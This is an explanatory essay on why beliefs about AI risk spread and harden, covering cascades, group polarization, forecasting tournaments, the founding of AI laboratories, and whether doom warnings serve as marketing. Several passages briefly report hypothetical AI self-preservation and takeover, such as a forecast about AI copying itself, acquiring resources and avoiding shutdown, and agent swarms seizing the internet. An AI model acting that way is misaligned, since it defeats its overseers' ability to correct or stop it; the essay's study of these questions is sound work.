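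Their main example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around a buried chemical dump. The informational half of the cascade works much like the investment queue. A resident who has never tested the water hears that three friends think it causes cancer, and decides that they cannot all be wrong. In the reputational half, one of those friends privately doubts the danger but says he is alarmed to avoid seeming stupid or callous. The resident does not know this, so she counts his stated alarm as evidence of the danger.

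Kuran and Sunstein thought alarm over Love Canal went beyond the scientific evidence, though others disagree. They also described officials who support action against a danger they think is minor as "reputational insurance", in case the public later decides it was serious. A minister who doubts that AI is dangerous might set up a committee on it for the same reason.

One open dissenter can relieve much of the pressure to agree. The psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines alongside actors who all gave the same wrong answer. Many subjects went along with the actors, but far fewer did when a single actor disagreed with the others.

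Social pressure can make people overstate their worries about AI or hide them. A researcher who privately puts p(doom) at 2 per cent may say 10 at a workshop where everyone else says 30. Another who privately thinks 10 per cent may say nothing in a university department that laughs at such talk. Kuran and Sunstein allow that social pressure can lead most people to dismiss a grave risk, and that a small community that ignores the prevailing opinion may be closer to the truth than the public. They also credit the activists who try to start these cascades with bringing neglected problems to light. Their theory explains why public statements are poor evidence of private belief, but it doesn't show whether statements about AI overstate or understate the danger.

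### Boulder and Colorado Springs

Social pressure should matter less when people answer in secret, so anonymous answers can show whether discussion changes private opinions as well as public ones. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie tested this in Colorado in 2005 (*What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, 2007). They brought together 63 citizens in small groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The groups from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, met separately from those from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Members recorded their opinions anonymously before and after talking.

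The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, and differences of opinion within the groups shrank. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) emphasizes that even the anonymous opinions became more extreme and more alike, so the members were not just saying what the others wanted to hear. Psychologists call this shift group polarization. In a group that leans one way, most of the arguments members hear favour that side, and people who held a view tentatively grow surer when they find that others share it.

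A group is sometimes right to become more extreme. If six people have each found a different piece of evidence that alone makes a claim 60 per cent likely, they should be about 92 per cent confident in the claim once they combine their evidence. AI engineers who compare separate experiments might likewise be right to end up more worried, or less worried, than any of them was before. But the people of Boulder and Colorado Springs moved in opposite directions on the same questions, so they cannot all have been moving towards the right answer.

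How a discussion is run affects whether the group polarizes. Sunstein (2000) notes that groups organised by the political scientist James Fishkin do not systematically polarize, probably because he gives them materials that set out the competing claims on each issue. Discussion seems to be most misleading when everyone already agrees and nobody is responsible for presenting the other side.

### Who joins and who leaves

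The average opinion in a group can also become more extreme without anyone changing their mind, because of who joins and who leaves. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 engineers, 100 expect AGI within ten years. A new AI company hires 20 of these believers and 18 of the 900 doubters. Every year, 5 per cent of the believers and 30 per cent of the doubters leave. After three years, about 17 believers and 6 doubters remain. Believers are a tenth of the original pool but almost three-quarters of the remaining staff.

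These figures are invented, but the mechanism applies wherever people choose their work partly because of their beliefs about it. People who fear AI, for instance, are more likely to take jobs in AI safety. The most frightened people can also leave. Gusterson probably missed those who had left Livermore, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. A laboratory may therefore end up full of people who expect AI to be very powerful but think that they, at least, can handle it.

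Selection and discussion reinforce each other. Sunstein (2009) argues that once a group has separated itself from outsiders, its members can dismiss what outsiders think, so nothing stops their views from becoming more extreme.

Self-selection also affects whom an outsider can consult. When Open Philanthropy looked into AI risk, its staff talked informally with researchers and investors who had already warned about it publicly, according to *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*. Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had real expertise in the subject. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about it more than the philosopher Nick Bostrom or the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had founded. He may well have been right, since few people spend years studying a danger they do not believe in. But for the same reason,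 the best-informed advisers were nearly all people who were already worried when they began studying it.

Even so, some engineers join an AI company because they have looked at the evidence more carefully than their friends, and once there, they can see systems that outsiders can't.

### Putting sceptics and worriers together

If people's views on AI risk came mainly from hearing only one side, talking at length with the other side should change those views. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include the economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has tried this twice.

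The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, and had incentives to write persuasive arguments. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Neither group had persuaded the other much, although they often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

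The blogger Scott Alexander objected that many participants were new to the arguments for AI risk, and that a few months of discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little. In the institute's second attempt, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues addressed this by having 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI work on this one question for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

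The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. These were the median answers to that question and several others:

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
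| Extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being because of AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's median fell by five points, but not all of the drop was due to the debate. Six members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap.

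Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group pointed out that when a more intelligent species arrives, as people did on most continents, less intelligent ones often die out. Both are reasonable generalisations from history, and in eight weeks of debate neither side learned a new fact that could help them choose between the two.

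The result counts against the idea that either camp simply copies whoever is speaking, but it is weaker evidence about copying within each camp. For both groups, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that participants trusted their peers to notice important news, but the study could not rule out a wish to fit in.

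Neither group was a neutral sample. Open Philanthropy's staff knew people who shared their concern. Superforecasters earned their title on questions that resolve within months or a few years, where expecting little change is often a good strategy, and nobody knows how well that skill carries over to forecasts about 2100. Each side had only 11 people, so different recruits could have changed the medians considerably.

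80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted a different result, that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within 1,000 years. The publisher, a charity that encourages people to take jobs reducing such risks, had a reason to like this finding, but the medians support it. Much of the disagreement was about speed, since both groups expected very capable AI this century but the sceptics thought its worst consequences would take far longer to arrive.

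### Agreement without copying

People may also agree because they have all seen the same thing. When passengers on a ship agree that it is raining, each of them can see the rain, so we don't need a theory of cascades to explain their agreement.

The 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, offers some evidence. It asked 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues when machines would match human performance. Most of the questions were the same as in a survey fourteen months earlier, before OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The expected date moved one to five decades closer, depending on how the question defined human-level performance.

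Shared evidence explains this shift fairly well. The researchers worked for many employers in many countries, and most of them had never met. They could all try the new systems, and their answers remained far apart, whereas a strong cascade would have brought them closer together. But they had also spent a year reading excited news reports and talking to excited colleagues. The 2022 survey had drawn about 700 people from only two venues, so the change in who was surveyed may explain part of the shift. Two similar definitions, machines doing every task and machines doing every job, also produced very different dates, which suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast to begin with.

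The adversarial collaboration supports the same conclusion. Its two groups had different friends and reading habits, but both could watch AI systems improve, and they gave almost identical chances of very capable AI by 2100. Their estimates about how a superintelligence would deal with people, which nobody has observed, differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Copying probably influences opinions about what very powerful AI would do more than it influences opinions about how fast AI is improving.

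### When the date passes

For decades psychologists taught that a failed prediction often makes believers more confident, even though it is evidence against their beliefs. Their main source was *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, had announced that a flood would destroy much of the world on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The three psychologists and their assistants joined the group without revealing that they were researchers.

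Neither the saucer nor the flood came. According to the book, Martin then received a message that her small group had spread so much light that God had called off the disaster, and the believers, who had avoided publicity, began telephoning reporters. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. People who had given up jobs and possessions could not bear to have been wrong, and each new convert made the belief easier to keep. He thought believers reacted this way only when they had one another for support. Members who waited alone for the flood mostly gave up the belief.

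In 2025 Thomas Kelly challenged this account in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, using recently opened archival papers. He found that the group had been seeking converts well before the predicted date, and that afterwards Martin recanted, the group broke up and the recruiting stopped. The researchers had also interfered by faking psychic messages, and Riecken had posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had brought on the story's climactic events. Kelly argues that the authors knew their central claims were false.

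Other historians may read the papers more kindly, but because of the interference alone, the book cannot show how believers behave when left to themselves. This weakens the idea that a failed prophecy generally strengthens belief, which relied heavily on the book, but it does not affect the laboratory experiments on cognitive dissonance.

A simpler explanation for why a group can look surer after a failure is that its doubters leave. Suppose five members of a group are 90 per cent confident in a belief and five are 50 per cent confident. A prediction fails, everyone's confidence drops by ten points, and those who now think the belief more likely false than true leave. The group's average confidence has risen from 70 to 80 per cent, although every member became less sure. Something like this may have happened to the followers of William Miller, who expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844.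 Most of them drifted away, and the Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of the minority who stayed.

Predictions about AI have failed too. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Moving the date after such a failure is evasive unless the forecaster also becomes less confident in the underlying theory. Suppose she considers two theories equally likely, one giving AGI a 90 per cent chance of arriving by a certain year and the other giving it 10 per cent. If the year passes without AGI, her confidence in the first theory should drop from 50 per cent to 10. If AGI had arrived, a sceptic who favoured the second theory should have made a correction of the same size.

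Many doom claims can't be checked soon enough to be useful, and if one came true, there might be nobody left to check it. Forecasters can address this by agreeing in advance on nearer events that would change their minds. The best such test in the adversarial collaboration concerned METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. Both groups forecast whether METR or a similar body would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said a real demonstration would worry them more than any theoretical argument had, and the concerned group said they would worry less if none came. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap of nearly 23 points between the groups by only about 1.2 points.

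## How did warnings about AI help to create the companies that build it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the writers forum users most often defer to about AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, when he was twenty, to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible. He assumed that such an intelligent mind would also be good. Over the next few years he came to think instead that a superintelligence would pursue whatever goals its makers had given it, intentionally or by accident, and that most such goals would be fatal to people. The institute began studying how to make AI safe, and later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

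Throughout this period, Yudkowsky still believed that machines would one day far surpass people. Few academic researchers at the time would discuss AGI seriously, so anyone who wanted to build it had a reason to seek out his circle.

### DeepMind's first investor

The venture capitalist Peter Thiel was an early funder of the institute (New Statesman, 2025). According to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, Yudkowsky introduced Thiel in 2010 to the founders of DeepMind, a London start-up that aimed to build AGI. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky only with a role in the introduction. Thiel invested, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for several hundred million dollars.

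DeepMind's founders knew the warnings well. Shane Legg, one of the three, told LessWrong readers in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century.

### The 2015 emails

In 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which set out the case for fearing superintelligent machines. O'Sullivan observes in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that the book became required reading in Silicon Valley. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter. Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, published two essays on the danger early in 2015. He thanked Holden Karnofsky, the researcher Dario Amodei and the head of Yudkowsky's institute for reading drafts.

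OpenAI's blog posts and Musk's later lawsuit against Altman made many of the founders' messages public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* puts them in order. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit to hold the technology for the world and start-up-style pay for the researchers.

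The atomic scientists had reasoned in much the same way about Germany. Both groups based their decision to build on a belief about a rival, and Altman offered Musk no evidence about how close Google was.

A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. Seven to ten people would start work on "the first general AI", and five governors, including Altman, Musk and Bill Gates, would decide how to use it. He and Musk had also been discussing a public letter on regulation. Altman suggested delaying it until the laboratory was under way, since he suspected more people would then support it. Musk agreed to both the plan and the delay.

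In November Greg Brockman, another founder, sent Musk a draft announcement. Musk told him that $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and that they should announce a commitment of $1 billion. He promised to cover whatever other donors did not. He gave $38 million in OpenAI's first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The founders had chosen the $1 billion figure partly for how it would compare with their rivals' budgets, much as the managers van Lente described had watched Shell and Japan.

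Warnings about AI also helped OpenAI hire. On 11 December, the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his recruits large counteroffers. OpenAI raised salaries by $100,000, but Altman also reported that the recruits were cheerful because DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Musk told the new staff that they were badly outgunned but had right on their side.

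Three weeks later a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the released version, warned Musk that giving AI away freely, as the founders planned, might increase the danger, and sent him a blog post making the case. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, accepted part of the argument. He replied that if an AI could improve itself very suddenly, openness would help an unscrupulous person who had enough computers build an unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should share less of its science as it came closer to AGI, though sharing everything was the right strategy for now, at least for recruitment. Musk answered "Yup", and neither man asked in that exchange whether the laboratory itself might add to the danger.

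In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought its chance of success would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, and added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Arthur Compton had reasoned the same way about German physicists in 1942. Sutskever replied that nobody could build such an AI yet because the field lacked key ideas, and he was right about the next three years.

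The lawsuit limits what anyone can conclude from these messages, because each side had reasons to publish some and not others. For instance, OpenAI published a November 2015 email in which Musk questioned the nonprofit structure, to show that he had no grounds for complaint. Readers have also disagreed about what the messages show. In the comments under *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman)*, one reader thought the founders had never properly discussed whether their plan would help. Another called this overstated, because Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence* and met Bostrom in 2015.

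In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Still, these messages are better evidence of the founders' reasoning than anything the founders have said since, because they wrote them privately and at the time.

### Fear of one's own partners

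In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI had 600 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI models, and estimated that one of Google's laboratories had about 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, and thought AGI might need up to $10 billion of hardware. Along with the request, he forecast that within three years robotics should be completely solved, AI should consistently win programming competitions and prove a long-standing theorem, and there should be convincing chatbots. Chatbots came closest to his schedule, with ChatGPT appearing in late 2022. AI systems reached the top of programming contests only in 2025, and nobody has completely solved robotics. Sutskever foresaw much of what AI would do, but he was too optimistic about the dates, which mattered most to someone deciding how much to spend that year.

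Since donations could not pay for so many chips, the founders discussed a for-profit company. Musk wanted initial control and more than half the shares. On 20 September Sutskever wrote to him, on behalf of himself and Brockman, that OpenAI existed "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one, but they thought the proposed structure would let Musk become a dictator himself. In the same email they asked Altman whether AGI was really his main motivation. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying, and left the board in February 2018. That December he put the chance of OpenAI being relevant at zero and wrote that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands, according to The Tech Emails Files.

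Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Karnofsky then led, had become a major donor. In March 2017 it announced $30 million for OpenAI over three years, and Karnofsky joined the board. The foundation expected more benefit from its influence over OpenAI's approach to safety and governance than from the money. It also disclosed that Amodei, by then at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Very few people were funding or doing this work, and many of them knew one another.

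The foundation's influence had limits. In September 2017 Altman told a colleague that "Holden", almost certainly Karnofsky, disliked the for-profit plan and might offer more money if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. There is less public evidence about their reasons, and most of it is what the founders have said since. Dario Amodei has said that his group expected models to keep becoming more capable as they grew, and thought that size alone would not make them safe. He has also said that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision. He gave these explanations when Anthropic was already competing with OpenAI for customers and staff, so they deserve more caution than the 2015 emails.

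People who had warned about AI continued to found companies to build it. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the same month he registered a new AI company, xAI. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence.

### Why a warning can recruit

Anyone who warns that a machine could take over the world has to persuade people that somebody could build it. Most listeners will want nothing to do with such a machine, but a few will have the skill or money to build one. They will have learned from the warning that it may be possible, and that whoever builds it first may decide what happens to everyone else.

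Altman described this effect in a post on 3 February 2023, which Smoking Robot (2023) reproduced. He wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". According to Altman, Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the subject seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman also suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize.

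The remark was partly a taunt. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (Digital Wala India, 2023) reports that Yudkowsky had said he wept alone at night after OpenAI's creation, and suggests that Altman might be trolling him. Altman's claim about DeepMind agrees with other accounts, but there is little evidence besides his word that Yudkowsky influenced OpenAI, and none of the 2015 emails in the collection mentions Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky could still have influenced OpenAI without being named, through Bostrom's book, which drew heavily on his ideas.

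People who fear AGI but build it anyway usually do so because they think it is safer in their own hands. Suppose a founder believes that AGI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if Google builds it, and a 10 per cent chance if she does. If she starts a laboratory and has an even chance of building AGI first, the risk appears to fall to 15 per cent. But if she is no more careful than Google, it stays at 20 per cent. Even if she is more careful, her arrival could make both laboratories hurry. If that raises the two risks by half, to 30 and 15 per cent, the overall risk rises to 22.5 per cent.

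The figures are invented, but the argument for entering depends heavily on how careful the founder thinks she is, and people seldom judge their own care well. Selection makes this worse. If a hundred capable people consider starting a laboratory and 95 decide they could not make AGI safer, the other five start companies, and they may be either the most careful people in the group or the most overconfident.

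The same reasoning can support opposite policies on how widely to share AI, though both arguments end with a careful group building AGI. In 2015 Altman and Musk thought that spreading the technology widely was the safest course. In 2023 a commenter on *AI #16*, a newsletter post on LessWrong, thought the greatest danger came from open models and careless laboratories, and hoped that a safety-conscious laboratory would reach AGI first and contain it.

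O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, describes the result as a race to the bottom. Each company justifies its speed by pointing to a less careful rival, such as a Chinese laboratory or Meta with its open models. He also calls Anthropic's emphasis on safety "theatre". That claim is harder to establish, because founders would build quickly whether they sincerely believed this justification or used it as an excuse.

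### How belief keeps going inside

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe four channels through which the community passes on its ideas: careers advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. A student might find the subject through a forum, get advice from 80,000 Hours, and take a fellowship that pays for a few months' work with an established researcher. She might then win a grant and join a laboratory where her colleagues have read the same essays. At every stage, someone who already accepts the basic argument helps decide whether she goes further.

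In a summary of the research for Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, Ahmed emphasises that members of the AI safety community have spread through industry, universities and policy organisations, and that their culture combines moral convictions with claims to knowledge. If a newcomer learns that good people work on AI risk, doubting the risk can feel like a moral failing. But Ahmed and colleagues chose to focus on this community and did not examine parallel ones in depth. Cancer researchers also recruit through fellowships and share a moral purpose, so showing whether AI safety is unusually closed would require a comparison with other fields.

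*A Genealogy of AI Safety* calls the subject a "one-donor field" because most of its money came from one source until about 2023, when government funding overtook philanthropy. But research did not follow grants closely, which suggests that grants alone did not determine what people believed was important. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. Researchers may have pursued it because it interested them, or because the laboratories paid them to.

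Outsiders have done little to check what the community reads. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Some writers assumed that a dangerous AI would be conscious, and one supposed that it would become aware of its own mortality. But the review left out blogs, books and commentaries, which Bareis and colleagues note dominate the debate. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's main arguments do not depend on a machine being conscious, so the review is better evidence about the academic papers than about what laboratory staff read.

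The journalist Karen Hao spent several days in OpenAI's offices in 2019 and later interviewed many current and former employees for *Empire of AI* (2025). UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Radically unpredictable times* (2025) summarizes the book as an account of how an idealistic nonprofit gave way to pressure for money and scale. Hao also reported that Sutskever once burned a wooden effigy at a leadership retreat to represent an AI that had turned against its makers. The ritual recalls Gusterson's account of the nuclear tests at Livermore. OpenAI did not cooperate with the book, however, and employees who leave after a quarrel are often more willing to talk than those who stay.

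Jasmine Sun, another journalist, has been interviewing researchers at the frontier laboratories for about an hour each, and asks them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. She told Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that almost all said they had no idea, and that most expected AI to take many jobs within a few years. Some kept building because they were hopeful about what AI would do for people. Others thought it was coming whatever they did, as Altman had written in 2015, and others wanted to secure their own place before AI created a "permanent underclass". A few influential people in the wider field did not care whether humans stayed in charge, though Sun did not think this view was common in the laboratories.

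Sun also found that "doomer" had become a low-status label in Silicon Valley, and she feared it was discouraging young people from working on safety. In some parts of the industry, then, social pressure now makes people play down their fears. Her interviews were off the record and some of her subjects were friends, which may have made them franker, but nobody else can check the quotations or tell how typical the speakers were.

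### Would the companies have arisen anyway?

Norbert Wiener, a founder of the study of automatic control, warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts. No company set out to build AGI in response. By 2015, however, investors had a technology they could believe in. In 2012, Sutskever and two colleagues at the University of Toronto had shown that a neural network, a program that learns from examples, could recognise objects in photographs far better than its rivals. Warnings about superintelligence played no part in this result, and large technology firms were soon hiring the people who could reproduce it.

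Facebook is the best evidence that AI development did not depend on the warnings. Its head, Mark Zuckerberg, called Musk's fears "hysterical", yet in a February 2016 email Brockman listed a Facebook engineer who earned $800,000 a year and a researcher to whom the company's AI laboratory had verbally offered about $1.25 million. Google had also built a large research group to improve its products, and in 2017 its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind OpenAI's GPT models. The first GPT model, in 2018, did not need a rich company either. Training it took only a handful of GPUs, and a university could in theory have done it, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by Transformer.

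Given all this, some companies would very likely be training large AI models today even if Yudkowsky had written nothing. It is less clear whether any of them would have made AGI their stated goal so early. DeepMind needed an investor when few would consider funding AGI. OpenAI asked researchers to turn down higher pay elsewhere, and its mission was part of what it offered them. In January 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool". He also reported that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that those people were very eager to invest.

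OpenAI's existence probably affected the timing too. Google had a capable chatbot in 2022 but had not released it to the general public when ChatGPT appeared, and it hurried to respond. The warnings therefore probably influenced who led the field and made the race start sooner. Whether it started one year sooner or five is a guess, because nobody can know what would have happened if Thiel had turned DeepMind down. Altman's "more than anyone else" is surely an exaggeration, because "anyone else" includes the people who invented the methods.

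The warnings also produced work that might not otherwise exist. Despite his criticism, O'Sullivan allows that the early theorists clarified questions of control and long-term risk, which later helped more practical research. In 2017, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training an AI on people's judgements about which of two results was better. Laboratories still use versions of it to make models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It also made ChatGPT pleasant enough to attract a hundred million users, so the safety research sped up the race as well.

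People who enter the field out of fear can reasonably answer that if AGI is coming anyway, staying out leaves it to people who do not worry, and that some safety problems can be studied only on the most advanced models. Their answer is strongest if they can stop something dangerous once they are inside. In 2015 Altman planned a rule requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released technology that might endanger humanity. The board tried to use its authority in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman because it thought he had not been candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

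## Are warnings of catastrophe a sales pitch or a sincere belief?

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. Some readers thought it was one, whatever Coxon intended, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of more than $1 trillion, and saying that AI could kill everyone also implies that it is powerful.

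### How fear could sell

In *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna accept that some signatories of public statements about AI risk are genuinely worried. Others, they argue, use the supposed danger as a flashy way to advertise their systems' power and attract money, either for their own companies, as with Musk and Altman, or for their own research centres. Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* quotes their summary, "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster." It also quotes the science writer Adam Becker, who argued in The Atlantic that even people who sincerely expect superintelligence to destroy humanity serve the same interests as people who expect it to solve every problem.

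Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of catastrophe help to sell AI, "intentional or not". He reasons that only an extraordinarily powerful product could justify the enormous sums invested in AI, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. Proof that Coxon was sincere would not refute this, because Serazio's claim is about the warning's effect, not its motive.

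A warning that AI might kill everyone can raise an AI company's valuation, because the claim about AI's power can add more to the valuation than the claim about its danger subtracts. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will transform the economy. The company would then be worth $5 trillion, and otherwise $0.5 trillion, so on average she values it at $1.4 trillion. A warning persuades her that AI is more powerful than she had thought. She raises the chance of a transformation to 40 per cent, but expects AI to kill everyone in a quarter of those cases. She now sees a 30 per cent chance that the company is worth $5 trillion, a 60 per cent chance that it is worth $0.5 trillion and a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies, which she counts as making it worthless. Her valuation rises to $1.8 trillion. Buying something else would not protect her either. The blogger TheZvi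 points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

Admitting a danger can also make the speaker more believable. In The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, the columnist Parmy Olson cites research going back to the 1940s which found that speakers are more persuasive when they concede the weaknesses in their argument, especially with educated or sceptical audiences.

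It is less clear that fear sells AI to ordinary customers. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found that they promoted empowerment and efficiency, showing AI organising book clubs and helping to write eulogies. One exception is a Super Bowl advertisement in which the actor Chris Hemsworth imagines Amazon's Alexa+ assistant killing him in several ways, but it treats the fear as a joke. If companies thought that warnings of extinction attracted subscribers, they would presumably mention extinction more often in their advertisements. The argument that fear sells AI is more convincing for investors, who are buying a share of what AI might become.

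Rules meant to prevent catastrophe could also favour large companies. If a government required $50 million of safety tests before anyone released an advanced model, a start-up with $20 million could not release one. Anthropic, which had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, would take in $50 million in little more than half a day.

### Promises too distant to check

Ordinary hype disappoints people once its deadline passes, as when a company promises a driverless car next year and doesn't deliver it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation in a vague and distant future. Nobody can show in the meantime that such a promise has failed, so it can attract money and attention for much longer.

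AGI suits this kind of promise because people disagree about what the term means, what AGI would be for, when it might arrive and what it would be worth. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that companies answer these questions with "sociotechnical fictions", imagined futures that people take seriously because they come from engineers rather than novelists. A vague purpose also helps companies survive disappointment. Insulin had a single purpose, so if it had not worked, its promoters could hardly have found another use for it. A company that fails to build AGI can still say that its chatbot was a step on the way.

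Venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies hoping that a few will grow enormously, are central to his account. When they back a company that promises to protect humanity's future, they can present a very risky investment as a moral duty. A claim of doom lets them do this, and it can be as hard to check as a promise of abundance.

The paper is theoretical and relies on statements by AI leaders, so it cannot show how much those statements influenced investors. Some warnings also have dates. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that could take over the entire internet. Anyone will be able to judge that forecast by September 2027. The term "deep hype" better describes Amodei's p(doom), his estimate of the probability that AI leads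 to catastrophe, because nobody can check it in advance. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) puts that estimate at between 10 and 25 per cent.

Belsunces Gonçalves also argues that promoting AGI makes regulation look obsolete, whereas the argument about large companies assumes that they want regulation. The two arguments may be true of different companies. But if a critic treats lobbying both for and against regulation as evidence of the same sales pitch, no lobbying could count as evidence against the theory.

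### GPT-2

Critics often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that the company had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and that it could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper, some code and a small version of the model with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. It withheld the full version, which had about 1.5 billion.

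OpenAI said it feared that people would use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a huge scale. It did not claim that GPT-2 could cause a catastrophe, and it was not sure it was right to withhold the model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which argued for releasing the model, quoted OpenAI's description of the decision as an "experiment". Press coverage was less restrained. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an appeal to the company to publish the model, described a flurry of stories about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". VentureBeat pointed out that outsiders could not fully check the results without the model.

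OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the process, explains that the intervals gave OpenAI time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew. By August it had released a version with 774 million parameters, and it said evidence of misuse could still change its plan for the largest one. It released the largest version in November, after finding "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

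Olson concludes that the only result was more curiosity about what OpenAI was building. Sceptics can also point out that Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that same year. Olson thinks Anthropic repeated the performance in April 2026, when it restricted access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview.

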